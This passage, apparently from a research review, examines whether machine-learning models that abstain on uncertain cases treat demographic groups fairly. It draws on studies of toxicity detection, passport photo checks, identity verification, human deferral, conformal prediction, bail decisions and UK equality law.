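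The explanation could still be right, because the study measured difficulty by the share of pupils who answered a question correctly. An algebra question for 15-year-olds may get the same difficulty score as a subtraction question for 9-year-olds, even though the algebra is harder in the sense Mitton and colleagues mean. A better test would compare older and younger pupils on the same questions. If that isn't possible, an evaluator could reweight the data so that both age groups have the same mix of questions. Pfohl and colleagues recommend this method for separating differences between groups from differences in their cases. Mitton and colleagues also don't report error rates or numbers of pupils by school year, so evidence on the other two causes is missing too.

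The quarter of pupils with the lowest accuracy had the fewest abstentions, at 16–17%. Mitton and colleagues see this as a strength of the method, because it means the models don't refer weak pupils to teachers by default. But it might also mean that the models often predict failure for these pupils with too much confidence, as in group E. The researchers warn that confident predictions of failure need more study before anyone uses the method in a classroom.

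### Comments that mention identity groups

Surana's toxicity detector had an overall calibration error of only 0.013 after ordinary training, but it appears to be miscalibrated within groups. About 91% of the 20,000 test comments mention no identity group, so they dominate the average, and their calibration error was 0.0099. The error was 0.029 to 0.134 higher for comments that mention the eight identity groups Surana measured, and Surana describes the model as systematically overconfident about these comments.

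The size of these gaps is doubtful. Surana computed calibration error by sorting the predictions into 15 bands of probability and averaging the mismatch across them. In a small sample, some bands hold only a few comments, so chance alone produces a mismatch. The error was 0.029 for the 566 comments that mention women and 0.134 for the 83 that mention Jewish people, and it tended to be larger for smaller groups. Chance would produce the same pattern, so part of the measured error may not be real.

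The abstention results are better evidence of overconfidence. When the model withheld half of its predictions, the error rate on comments with no identity group was close to zero, but confident errors remained on comments that mention white people. For example, the model gave a 91% probability of toxicity to "His skin is white like the Clintons." A confidence threshold of 0.9 would not withhold that prediction, so a moderation system might delete a harmless comment without human review. Surana reports error rates for each group but not abstention rates, so the study doesn't show which groups the model abstained on most often.

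Neither of two standard remedies fixed the calibration problem. Temperature scaling divides all the model's raw scores by a single number to make its probabilities more accurate. The best value was 1, which changes nothing, because the scores were already accurate for the great majority of comments. Surana also gave more weight to comments from small groups during training. This made the model better at ranking harmless comments about identity groups below toxic ones, but it increased the calibration gap from 0.077 to 0.232 for comments that mention white people, and from 0.085 to 0.230 for those that mention Black people. Reweighting gives existing examples more influence without adding the variety that new examples would.

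### Photos and faces

Systems that screen photos act much like the selection function *g*, since they decide which images go further. The UK's online passport service, for example, automatically checks whether an applicant's mouth is closed and the background is plain enough. For the BBC's *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women* (2020), journalists submitted 1,130 photos of politicians from around the world, balanced by skin tone and gender. All the photos met the official rules, so every "poor quality" verdict was a mistake.

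| Photos wrongly judged to be poor quality | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 22% | 15% |
| Lighter skin | 14% | 9% |

The checker was four times as likely to fail photos of women with the darkest skin as photos of women with the lightest. A researcher at the Alan Turing Institute independently reproduced the results. The difference can't be due to one group submitting more photos that broke the rules, but the results don't show whether the fault lay in the training data or the scores. The BBC couldn't ask the supplier because the government declined to name it.

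The Home Office knew about the problem before it launched the service. Its user research found that people with very light or very dark skin had difficulty providing an acceptable photo, but the department judged the overall performance "sufficient to deploy", according to the BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin*.

It is unclear how much has changed since. In March 2021, Biometric Update's *UK still to apply updates to biased biometric passport scanning software* reported that the Passport Office had not deployed an updated version of its photo-checking software. In early 2024 the government told Parliament that "extensive testing" had optimised the algorithm, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*. Someone would have to repeat the BBC's test to find out whether the gap has closed.

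Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, examined the quality scores that such filters use. They tested every measure in a draft international standard on four collections of photos, and labelled the skin tone of 902 people by hand. Most measures, including the overall quality score, showed no clear differences by age, gender or skin tone. The exceptions were average brightness and dynamic range (the spread between light and dark), on which people with darker skin scored lower.

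These are score distributions, not rejection rates. A filter that uses only the overall score might treat skin tones alike, while one that also requires a minimum brightness would reject more people with darker skin. This is a form of miscalibration, because the same brightness score can come from a badly lit photo of one person and a well-lit photo of another. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) proposes measuring exposure on the white of the eye instead of the skin.

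Sometimes the camera is at fault. In tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), some systems had difficulty correctly exposing photos of people with darker skin and, to a lesser extent, those with very light skin, according to MeriTalk's *DHS report facial rec results promising despite tech issues*. A badly exposed photo may be hard for any predictor, but the difficulty lies in the recorded data rather than in the people themselves, since a better camera would have produced an easier photo.

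Comparing several systems on the same task can show whether a gap is avoidable. In DHS tests that Sirotin (2022) presented, the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, while the median system missed its target for volunteers with darker skin. The task can therefore be done well for every group, so the median system's shortfall wasn't inevitable.

Results also vary widely among systems that compare a selfie with an identity document. Earlier tests by the US General Services Administration (GSA) found "disproportionately high" false rejection rates for African Americans (FedScoop, *GSA tests find facial matching tech has 'disproportionately high' false rejection rates*). *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) then tested five products for the agency. Between August 2023 and April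 2024, 3,991 people with genuine documents tried each product on their own phones.

The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of people and the worst wrongly rejected 53.1%. One product, which wrongly rejected 15.8% overall, rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often. Another rejected significantly fewer Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than average. Two showed no statistically clear differences between groups, but the test could miss large ones. For the best product, Fatima and colleagues accepted any group's rate between 6% and 15% as equitable, so it could have rejected one group more than twice as often as another and still passed.

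A rejection in this study could be an abstention, for example because the photo was too poor to use, or a wrong answer, such as a judgement that the faces didn't match. Fatima and colleagues left the analysis of causes to future work. They also excluded people who dropped out partway, and these people may have had the most trouble.

Age can matter more than skin tone for some checks. Many services run a "liveness" check to stop someone from holding up a photo of another person. Active checks tend to use video. In a DHS test with 660 people, they had an error rate of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for people aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Passive checks were faster and more consistent, and the median passive system made no errors with genuine users. Switching to a passive check may therefore help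 older users more than collecting more data for an active one.

### Voices

Voice systems can also reject people, as when a smart speaker stays silent because it failed to detect its wake-up phrase. In *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026) tested a Spanish detector with one threshold for everyone and found small differences by sex, age and accent. Its F1 score, which combines missed phrases and false alarms, ranged from 0.978 for speakers from northern Spain to 0.996 for people aged 21 to 30. Hiding random bands of sound frequencies during training cut the largest gap between age groups by 84%. However, the test had only 47 speakers, and F1 doesn't show how often the detector missed the phrase.

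The problem with thresholds is clearer in speaker verification, which checks identity by voice. *SVEva Fair* (2021) found that two recordings of the same woman scored low more often than two recordings of the same man, so at a given false acceptance rate the system would wrongly reject more women than men. *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive thresholding* (Jain and Wang, 2021) also found that false rejection rates differed by gender and age, and reduced them for some groups by giving each group its own threshold.

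A low rejection rate can also harm a group. At the threshold that worked best overall in *SVEva Fair*, the system accepted impostors posing as Indian women 13 times as often as average. A stricter threshold would protect these women better, but it would also reject them more often when they tried to use their own accounts.

### Equal rates and fairness

The GSA describes similar rejection rates for all groups as the ideal, which makes sense for its study because everyone in it was genuine and should have passed. But abstention rates usually cover a mix of cases, including some where the model should abstain, so equal rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

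Equal abstention rates aren't necessary for fairness. The model abstains on 20% of group A and 40% of group B, and its confidence is accurate for both. To match group A's rate, it would have to answer 200 more of group B's ambiguous cases, and about 60 of those answers would be wrong. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.2, as in the example of Chow's rule. Answering the 200 cases would then have an expected loss of 60, compared with 40 for abstaining, so equal rates would leave group B worse off.

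This argument assumes that an abstention is equally harmful to people in both groups, and it takes the recorded data as given. If group B's cases are ambiguous because its clinics have worse scanners, the higher abstention rate reflects an injustice, but forcing the model to guess would add wrong answers without fixing the scanners.

Equal abstention rates aren't always sufficient for fairness. Suppose group A and a new group F each have 1,000 people, and the model would be right about 860 in each group if it answered everyone. It abstains on 200 people in each. In group A, it withholds 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones. In group F, its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, so it withholds 190 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

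| | Group A | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong answers given | 80 | 130 |
| Error rate among answers given | 10% | 16.25% |

An audit that compared only abstention rates would find no difference between these groups, even though group F receives 50 more wrong answers. Mitton and colleagues' study found similar abstention rates for girls and boys but doesn't report error rates by gender, so this result is only partly reassuring.

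## What happens to the people the model declines to judge?

Coverage and error rates describe what the model does, but a person without a prediction still needs a diagnosis, a loan decision or an answer. The outcome for that person depends on the fallback, which is whatever happens after the model abstains. A radiologist may read the scan, a bank may put the application in a queue, or a website may turn the applicant away. In medicine, a language model could also ask for more information about the patient. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests asking for information and handing the case to a clinician separately, because earlier tests of abstention didn't distinguish between them.

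### Accuracy for everyone in a group

For each group, the accuracy of the whole system is an average of the model's accuracy and the fallback's, weighted by the share of people each one handles:

system accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy + abstention rate × fallback accuracy

Fallback accuracy is the share of withheld cases that the fallback gets right. In the earlier example with normally distributed margins, a threshold lowered the model's accuracy for group B from 40% to 32%. Suppose every withheld case goes to a human reviewer who is right 85% of the time in both groups. Group B's system accuracy is then 0.332 × 0.318 + 0.668 × 0.85, or 67%.

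| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no abstentions | 93% | 40% |
| Abstention rate with the threshold | 30% | 67% |
| Selective accuracy | 99% | 32% |
| System accuracy with an 85% accurate fallback | 95% | 67% |
| Fallback accuracy needed to break even | 80% | 44% |
| Share of everyone who gets a right answer if there is no fallback | 69% | 11% |

Group B gains 27 percentage points and group A gains less than two, even though the threshold made the model's remaining answers worse for group B and better for group A. Two-thirds of group B now go to a reviewer who is far more accurate than the model. The other third still get the model's answer, which is wrong 68% of the time, so group B would do even better if the reviewer handled all its cases.

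Abstention raises a group's system accuracy if the fallback is right more often than the model would have been on the withheld cases. The model would have been right on 80% of group A's withheld cases and 44% of group B's. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time would therefore raise group B's accuracy from 40% to 51% and lower group A's from 93% to 87%. But reviewers may not be equally accurate for both groups. If they were right on only 40% of group B's withheld cases, its system accuracy would be 37%, below the 40% it would have with no abstentions.

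If the fallback is denial, group A loses 30% of its answers and group B loses 67%. Denying a loan is right for applicants who would have defaulted and wrong for those who would have repaid, so the fallback's accuracy depends on how many of the withheld applicants would have defaulted. An evaluator can see the wrong denials by applying the formula only to the people in each group who would have repaid.

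The formula doesn't count delay, which needs its own measure.

### Learning when to defer

The break-even condition suggests that a model should compare itself with the fallback before it abstains. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this learning to defer. The output of their system is

(1 − *s*) × the model's prediction + *s* × the human's decision

where *s* is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it doesn't. The training penalty depends on the model's error when it answers and on the human's error when it defers. The model therefore learns to keep an uncertain case if the human would probably do worse.

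Chow's rule, by contrast, gives every abstention the same penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same training objective if the human's loss is the same in every case and the penalty is suitably adjusted. They illustrate varying loss with a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. The model would normally abstain on these, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain prediction. Similarly, a model should defer less often on a group if the human is biased against that group.

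The researchers tested this on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using other neural networks in place of human decision-makers. In one test, they made the simulated judge unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The model learned to defer less often on younger defendants and more often on older ones. The systems that were most accurate overall were also the most accurate for their worst-served subgroup, so they didn't gain overall accuracy by doing worse on that subgroup.

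The simulated judge had information that no real judge has: whether each defendant went on to commit a violent offence. It also made the same decisions whatever the model did. Real people may decide differently once they know that a model has declined to answer.

### How people respond to a deferral

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested how well people judge the cases a model defers to them. The task was to tell whether photos from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. On a balanced set of photos, individual volunteers were right 96% of the time and the model 97%. The researchers then recruited 198 people online to judge photos on which the model had deferred. With no information about the model, they were right only 58% of the time.

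The recruits may have been less skilled than the volunteers, but the photos were also harder. When people weren't shown the model's prediction, they correctly classified 66% of the photos the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong. The same cases are often hard for both people and models, so an evaluator has to measure fallback accuracy on the withheld cases. Using the 96% figure in the formula would greatly overstate the benefit of deferring.

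Each participant judged 80 photos, 20 under each of four conditions: no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, and both the notice and the prediction. Accuracy rose from 58.4% with no message to 61.9% with the notice alone, perhaps because people looked more carefully at photos they expected to be hard. Adding the prediction to the notice removed most of the gain. The averages Bondi and colleagues report imply an accuracy of about 59% with both.

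The predictions did harm because people followed them more when the model was wrong. People had little independent reason to reject its answer on photos it misclassified, and seeing the prediction alone reduced their accuracy to 42%. When the model classified a photo correctly, most people already agreed with it, so the prediction could help less.

In medicine, a deferral notice had a less welcome effect. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients in written cases based on real hospital records. Each patient had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of them. The clinicians treated three patients without the model and then six with it. One group saw all the model's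 predictions, including wrong ones, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of wrong predictions.

The table shows the results for the conditions the model got wrong and for a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld to make the test more realistic.

| | No model | Prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
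| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Developers often estimate the benefit of deferral from people's past decisions without a model. Here, that would mean assuming that clinicians miss 31% of needed treatments, when they actually missed 42% after a deferral. This increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not.

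Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though all of them had confirmed in advance that a deferral didn't mean this. Clinicians may also have paid more attention to the diseases for which they could see a prediction. This could explain the difference from the wildlife experiment, in which the model made one prediction or none. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed only two percentage points more treatments than without the model, compared with 13 for those who hadn't. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also more likely to be physicians, older and male.

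The main results don't compare groups of patients, but if the model abstained more often on one group, that group would suffer more of this harm. Suppose the model abstains on 67% of the patients who need treatment in group B and 30% of those in group A, and each abstention raises the chance of a missed treatment by 11 percentage points. Group B would then have about seven extra missed treatments per 100 patients who need treatment, and group A about three.

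### Showing several possible answers

Instead of staying silent, an uncertain model can give a short list of possible answers and let a person choose. Conformal prediction is a common way to build such lists, which its users call prediction sets. It uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off for the model's scores, so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Sets are longer when the model is less certain. (Papers on this method call the rate "coverage", but it differs from the share of inputs on which a model predicts, so the term here is inclusion rate.)

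In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 450 people who had to identify objects in photos, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. People who saw conformal sets were more accurate than those who had no help or always saw the model's three most likely answers. For emotions, accuracy was 59% with conformal sets and 55% with three answers. But for objects that the model often misidentified, such as bandages and batteries, people tended to do worse with the sets than without them.

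*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up trial with 600 people that tested whether this unevenness affects demographic groups. The trial compared ordinary conformal sets with sets adjusted to have the same inclusion rate in every group, which many researchers had treated as the standard of fairness. In one task, participants saw a photo of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. The table shows how the sets changed the odds of a correct answer compared with no help.

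| Apparent age of the person in the photo | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal inclusion rates |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | +34% | +37% |
| Middle | +20% | +19% |
| Older | +8% | −9% |
| Unknown | +6% | −9% |

The model was less accurate on photos of older people. To include the right answer equally often for each group, it had to give longer sets of answers for groups where it was less accurate and shorter sets for the others. The largest difference in average length between groups grew from 0.75 to 3.16 answers, and long sets are less useful to the person choosing. The falls of 9% aren't statistically clear on their own, but equal inclusion rates also made the benefit less equal in the other two tasks, which used biographies and speech recordings.

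Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets equally long instead, but their results only partly support this. In the biography task, another method produced sets whose average length differed by just 0.01 answers between biographies of men and women, yet the odds of a correct answer rose by 91% for biographies of women and 42% for those of men. More generally, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that an inclusion rate has no clear connection to a decision-maker's goals. An evaluator who wants equal outcomes therefore needs to measure people's final decisions in each group.

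### When people overrule a model

A person who sees a model's recommendation can overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how well 62 bail judges in a large eastern US city did this. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled the recommendation in 18% of almost 38,000 cases.

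Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so court records alone don't show whether a judge was right to detain someone. Angelova and colleagues estimated these missing outcomes using judges who released almost everyone below a given risk score. They could do this because it was effectively random whether defendants arrested at the same time and place appeared before a lenient or a strict judge. They then compared the defendants each judge released with those the algorithm would have released at the same overall rate, so that a judge wouldn't look more skilled just by detaining more people.

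When the judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have. Nearly 70% did no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to overrule. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. In a survey, the more skilled judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled put more on demographic factors such as race.

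These figures don't measure how accurate people would be on the cases an abstaining model leaves to them. The judges saw every recommendation and chose when to depart from it, whereas an abstaining model determines which cases go to a human, who doesn't see its prediction. But the variation between judges matters in both arrangements, because when a human decides a case, the outcome depends on which human decides it.

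Withholding a recommendation can also remove a protection for the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that recommendations change how risky a decision is for the judge, for example by giving the judge something to point to if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, defendants would lose that protection when the algorithm abstains.

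### Two tracks or a warning

*Unequal Uncertainty* describes abstention as a two-track process, in which some people get a decision informed by a model and others get one made by a human without the model's help. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives each answer a probability of one half. An entropy threshold is therefore equivalent to a confidence threshold, with a confidence of 0.8 corresponding to an entropy of about 0.72.

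The paper works through two hypothetical cases. In the first, a bank uses a model to predict whether applicants will default. Applicants from groups historically excluded from lending may have thin or noisy credit records, so the model is more often uncertain about them. Two people equally likely to repay may then be treated differently, because one gets a quick decision with the model's help and the other waits for a loan officer whose judgement may differ from a colleague's. The officer also can't use any information in the withheld prediction.

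In the second case, a judge uses predictions of reoffending in sentencing. The model may abstain more often on women and people from racial minorities if its training data contain too few of them. When it abstains, the judge decides unaided, which is the normal procedure in court. But this could make treatment less consistent across groups that already face unequal sentencing, and a sentencing mistake does more harm than a refused loan.

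In both cases the human, like the model, has to predict an event that hasn't happened yet. The paper doesn't measure how accurate the unaided decisions would be, so it can't show that the second track leads to more errors. An applicant sent to a careful loan officer might be better off than one who gets a confident but wrong prediction. But longer waits and inconsistent officers are disadvantages even if accuracy is the same.

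As an alternative, *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends "selective friction", in which the model always shows its prediction but adds a yellow flag if it is uncertain. Everyone then goes through the same process, and the human decision-maker still has the information in the prediction. Wisconsin's supreme court required something similar in *State v Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, if the score wasn't the only basis for a sentence, and it required five written warnings about the tool's limits. But those warnings accompany every score, so a judge can't use them to identify the least reliable scores.

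### What UK equality law requires

The legality of either approach in the UK depends mainly on the Equality Act 2010, which separates direct from indirect discrimination.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Apart from narrow statutory exceptions, an organisation can't defend it by showing it had a good reason. A rule that doesn't mention the characteristic can still qualify, but UK courts have generally required an "exact correspondence" between the rule's criterion and the characteristic, as there is between pregnancy and being female. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that a model's uncertainty, which also depends on the quality of a person's data, conflicts within that data and how well the model fits, is too loosely connected to any protected characteristic to meet this test. The paper treats the question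 as open, because some legal scholars argue that an algorithm's reliance on close proxies can amount to direct discrimination.

Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. It involves three steps:

- The organisation applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone. A rule to withhold predictions above a certain level of uncertainty fits this description.
- The rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The paper argues that more frequent diversion into a slower and less consistent process is enough. The claim is stronger if the cause is poor calibration within the group, since the developer could have corrected it.
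- The organisation fails to show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Making fewer wrong decisions against people would be a legitimate aim, but the organisation must also show that abstention serves it. It would need evidence that its human reviewers do better than the model on the withheld cases. High selective accuracy wouldn't be enough, because it excludes those cases.

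The organisation must also show that abstention is reasonably necessary, which is difficult if a less discriminatory option would achieve the same aim. The paper lists recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, and selective friction as alternatives. Separate thresholds are a doubtful choice because they would still send some people to the second track, and setting a person's threshold by race or sex could itself be direct discrimination, for which there is almost no defence.

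Selective friction could also be indirect discrimination, because the yellow flags would appear more often for some groups. But a claimant would need evidence that the flags lead to worse decisions, since nobody goes through a separate process. Friction would also be easier to justify because it doesn't withhold information. If the flags did lead to biased decisions, the organisation would have to consider further measures, such as better explanations or training.

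Public bodies have an additional duty to consider how their actions affect equality. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant didn't have to prove that the software was biased. *Unequal Uncertainty* concludes that a public body should ask a supplier about calibration within groups before buying a model. Neither *Bridges* nor *Loomis* was about withholding uncertain predictions, so both are only indirect guides to how a court would treat an abstention rule.

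### The weaknesses of friction

*Unequal Uncertainty* prefers friction on legal grounds but acknowledges that it may not improve decisions. The main risk it identifies is that a reviewer will overrule an uncertain prediction that favours the applicant. For instance, the model may rate an applicant as low risk but flag the rating as uncertain, and the lender may then refuse the loan. The lender may know something the model doesn't, but the flag may also give a prejudiced lender a reason to ignore a favourable prediction. Some applicants would then be worse off than if the model had decided alone.

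Overruling an unfavourable prediction could help people the model has little data on. According to the paper, this can't be expected to happen reliably. It cites Angelova and colleagues for the claim that most "lender overrides" are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. But that study looked at bail judges, so it is more relevant to the reoffending case than to the credit case. Loan officers have different information and incentives, and could be better or worse at spotting the model's mistakes.

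A reviewer may also accept the prediction despite the flag, especially when short of time, and frequent flags are easier to ignore. The experiment by Bondi and colleagues included a condition much like friction, in which people saw both the prediction and a notice that the model had deferred. They were less accurate than people who saw only the notice. The participants were members of the public looking for animals, so judges or lenders might respond differently, but the result is evidence against assuming that more information leads to better decisions.

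Friction, like abstention, also depends on accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty. *Unequal Uncertainty* assumes that the uncertainty shown to the reviewer is accurate, although elsewhere it assumes that the model may be miscalibrated within groups. If a model is confidently wrong about patients who have fluid around the lung but no chest drain, their scans will have no yellow flag.

Data protection law may also encourage organisations to add a reviewer who changes little. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people in the UK have safeguards when a significant decision about them is solely automated, including the right to contest it and to have a human intervene. A decision counts as solely automated only if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act lets the government specify what counts as meaningful, and *Unequal Uncertainty* describes the boundary as unsettled. A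 lender might take a decision outside these safeguards just by looking at a flagged prediction and approving it without much thought. Confident predictions raise a similar problem under abstention, because a reviewer may approve them automatically.

To make such reviews harder to fake, the paper recommends that organisations record the model's uncertainty, whether it abstained or showed a flag, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. If they also recorded each person's group and eventual outcome, an evaluator could compare the reviewers' accuracy with the model's on the same uncertain cases. The outcome would still be missing for refused borrowers and detained defendants, so the evaluator would have to estimate it with a method like the one in the bail study.

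## Can abstention be designed to be fair?

A plain confidence threshold contains no fairness rule, so any effect it has on the gaps between groups is incidental. Researchers disagree about whether that effect is usually good. Several teams have added a fairness requirement to the abstention rule, each with its own definition of what should be equal across groups.

### Abstaining with no fairness rule

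Some predictions depend on luck. If a developer had trained the model on a slightly different sample, the same person might have received the opposite answer. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by training 101 copies of a model, each on a different random resample of the same data. They define a prediction's self-consistency as the chance that two copies agree about it:

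self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

Here *B* is the number of copies, of which *B*₀ predict "no" and *B*₁ predict "yes". Self-consistency is 1 if all the copies agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly, in which case any one copy's answer is close to a coin toss. In the main experiments, the system gives the majority answer if self-consistency is at least 0.75 and abstains otherwise. With 101 copies, at least 87 must agree for the system to answer.

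On COMPAS, a widely used set of records about criminal defendants, nearly a quarter of the predictions from one type of model were close to coin tosses, and almost half fell below 0.75. The table shows how abstaining on such cases changed error rates on three datasets.

| Dataset and type of error | Groups | Average single model | With abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), false negatives | Women / men | 5.3% / 11.6% | 3.5% / 7.6% |
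| New York mortgages, false negatives | Hispanic or Latino / others | 10.1% / 9.4% | 3.3% / 2.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), false positives | Non-white / white | 14.7% / 12.6% | 11.4% / 8.4% |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that most common benchmarks are close to fair once one accounts for arbitrary predictions. Abstention is only part of the reason. In the mortgage and reoffending data, the fairness gap was already small when averaged over many individual models, and abstention made it slightly larger, though the increase for reoffending could be chance. The researchers argue that earlier studies found larger gaps because those studies tested only a few models, and the gap varies widely between models.

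A gap that is small in percentage points can also be large as a ratio. Hispanic and Latino mortgage applicants had 1.07 times the false negative rate of other applicants before abstention and 1.5 times afterwards.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. Their benchmark applies several measures of uncertainty, including self-consistency, to five standard classification datasets. Abstaining on uncertain cases reduced the error rate. But the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, which is zero under demographic parity, sometimes shrank and sometimes grew, much as it did when the model abstained at random. The results on ACS Income, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high income, were as follows.

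| Method | Share answered | Error rate | Gap in positive predictions | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 22% | 18 points | 17 points |
| Abstention by self-consistency | 89% | 19% | 19 points | 16 points |
| Abstention at random | 88% | 22% | 17 points | 15 points |
| Thresholds adjusted for demographic parity | 100% | 23% | 3 points | 14 points |

Rosenblatt and Witter write that this seems "directly opposed" to one of Cooper and colleagues' main claims. The two don't conflict for demographic parity, because Cooper and colleagues measured gaps in error rates. Even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity if the groups' recorded outcomes differ, so removing errors won't necessarily close the demographic parity gap.

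The equalized odds results are harder to reconcile, because that measure does compare error rates. Abstention by self-consistency reduced the gap by one point, which means little when each figure is uncertain by about five points. The model abstained on only 11% of cases, whereas Cooper and colleagues' threshold can withhold almost half, which may explain the difference. The two teams also used different models and divided people into groups differently. Both sets of results support the narrower claim that abstaining on uncertain cases lowers the overall error rate but doesn't reliably close the gaps between groups.

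*FairlyUncertain* also found that self-consistency can depend heavily on the maximum depth of the model's decision trees, a setting that barely affects accuracy. Rosenblatt and Witter varied the depth and recorded how much each person's uncertainty score changed. For the most affected person in the ACS Income data, the self-consistency score had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to about 0.5, compared with 0.10 for a score computed directly from the model's probability. An arbitrary choice of depth can therefore affect which predictions are withheld, even though the method is meant to withhold arbitrary predictions.

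### Equal approval rates among people who get an answer

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let the developer choose how often the model abstains on each group. Their method then minimises errors while requiring demographic parity among the people who receive a prediction. A lender could have the model decide on 90% of the applicants in each group, for example, and approve the same share of those applicants in every group. The method has four steps:

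1. Train any classifier that estimates the probability of a positive outcome.
2. Collect more cases from each group, without needing to know their outcomes.
3. Solve an optimisation problem that gives two numbers for each group, one to control its abstention rate and one to control its rate of positive predictions.
4. Use these numbers to set each group's cut-off between "yes" and "no" and the range of probabilities in which the model abstains.

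Both constraints concern what the model outputs, not whether those outputs are correct. Steps 2 to 4 therefore don't require known outcomes, and even an inaccurate classifier can satisfy both constraints.

Schreuder and Chzhen prove limits on how far the results can differ from the targets. With two groups and 10,000 extra cases from each, the share of a group that gets a prediction is within about 2.4 percentage points of the target, with 95% probability. The guarantee for parity is much weaker. At 90% coverage, it ensures only that a group's approval rate is within about 30 percentage points of the overall rate.

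The method did well in experiments on the Adult data and on German credit records, with abstention rates from 1% to 20%. On the German data, abstaining on 1% of people made the predictions much fairer while keeping the original accuracy. However, each test set contained only 200 people, so 1% is two people, and the results varied a lot between repetitions.

Schreuder and Chzhen warn that they assume someone will handle the withheld cases accurately and fairly. An invented example shows why doing both may be impossible. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 40 of 100 in group B, and the model knows which ones. If it has to decide on everyone, equal approval rates require at least 20 wrong decisions. If it can abstain on 20 people in each group, it can approve 40 and refuse 40 in each, with no errors. The withheld cases are then 20 people in group A who would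 repay and 20 in group B who would not, so deciding them accurately would make the approval rates unequal again.

To do this, the model has to abstain on 20 good applicants in group A and 20 bad ones in group B. An accurate loan officer would approve the 20 from group A and refuse the 20 from group B, so the final approval rates would be 60% and 40%, the same as without a parity requirement. If the officer instead approved equal numbers from both groups, 20 of the 40 decisions would be wrong. Abstention has therefore only moved the trade-off between parity and accuracy from the model to the loan officer.

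The method also needs to know each applicant's group at the time of the decision, which brings back the legal risk of separate thresholds.

### Making confidence mean the same in every group

*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2021) changes how the model learns so that a single threshold works better for every group. The training aims for sufficiency, a property of the internal features that the model computes from each input before making a prediction. The features are sufficient if, once you know them, also knowing a person's group doesn't help you predict the outcome. This is written *Y* ⊥ *D* | Φ(*X*), where *Y* is the outcome, *D* is the group and Φ(*X*) is the set of features for input *X*.

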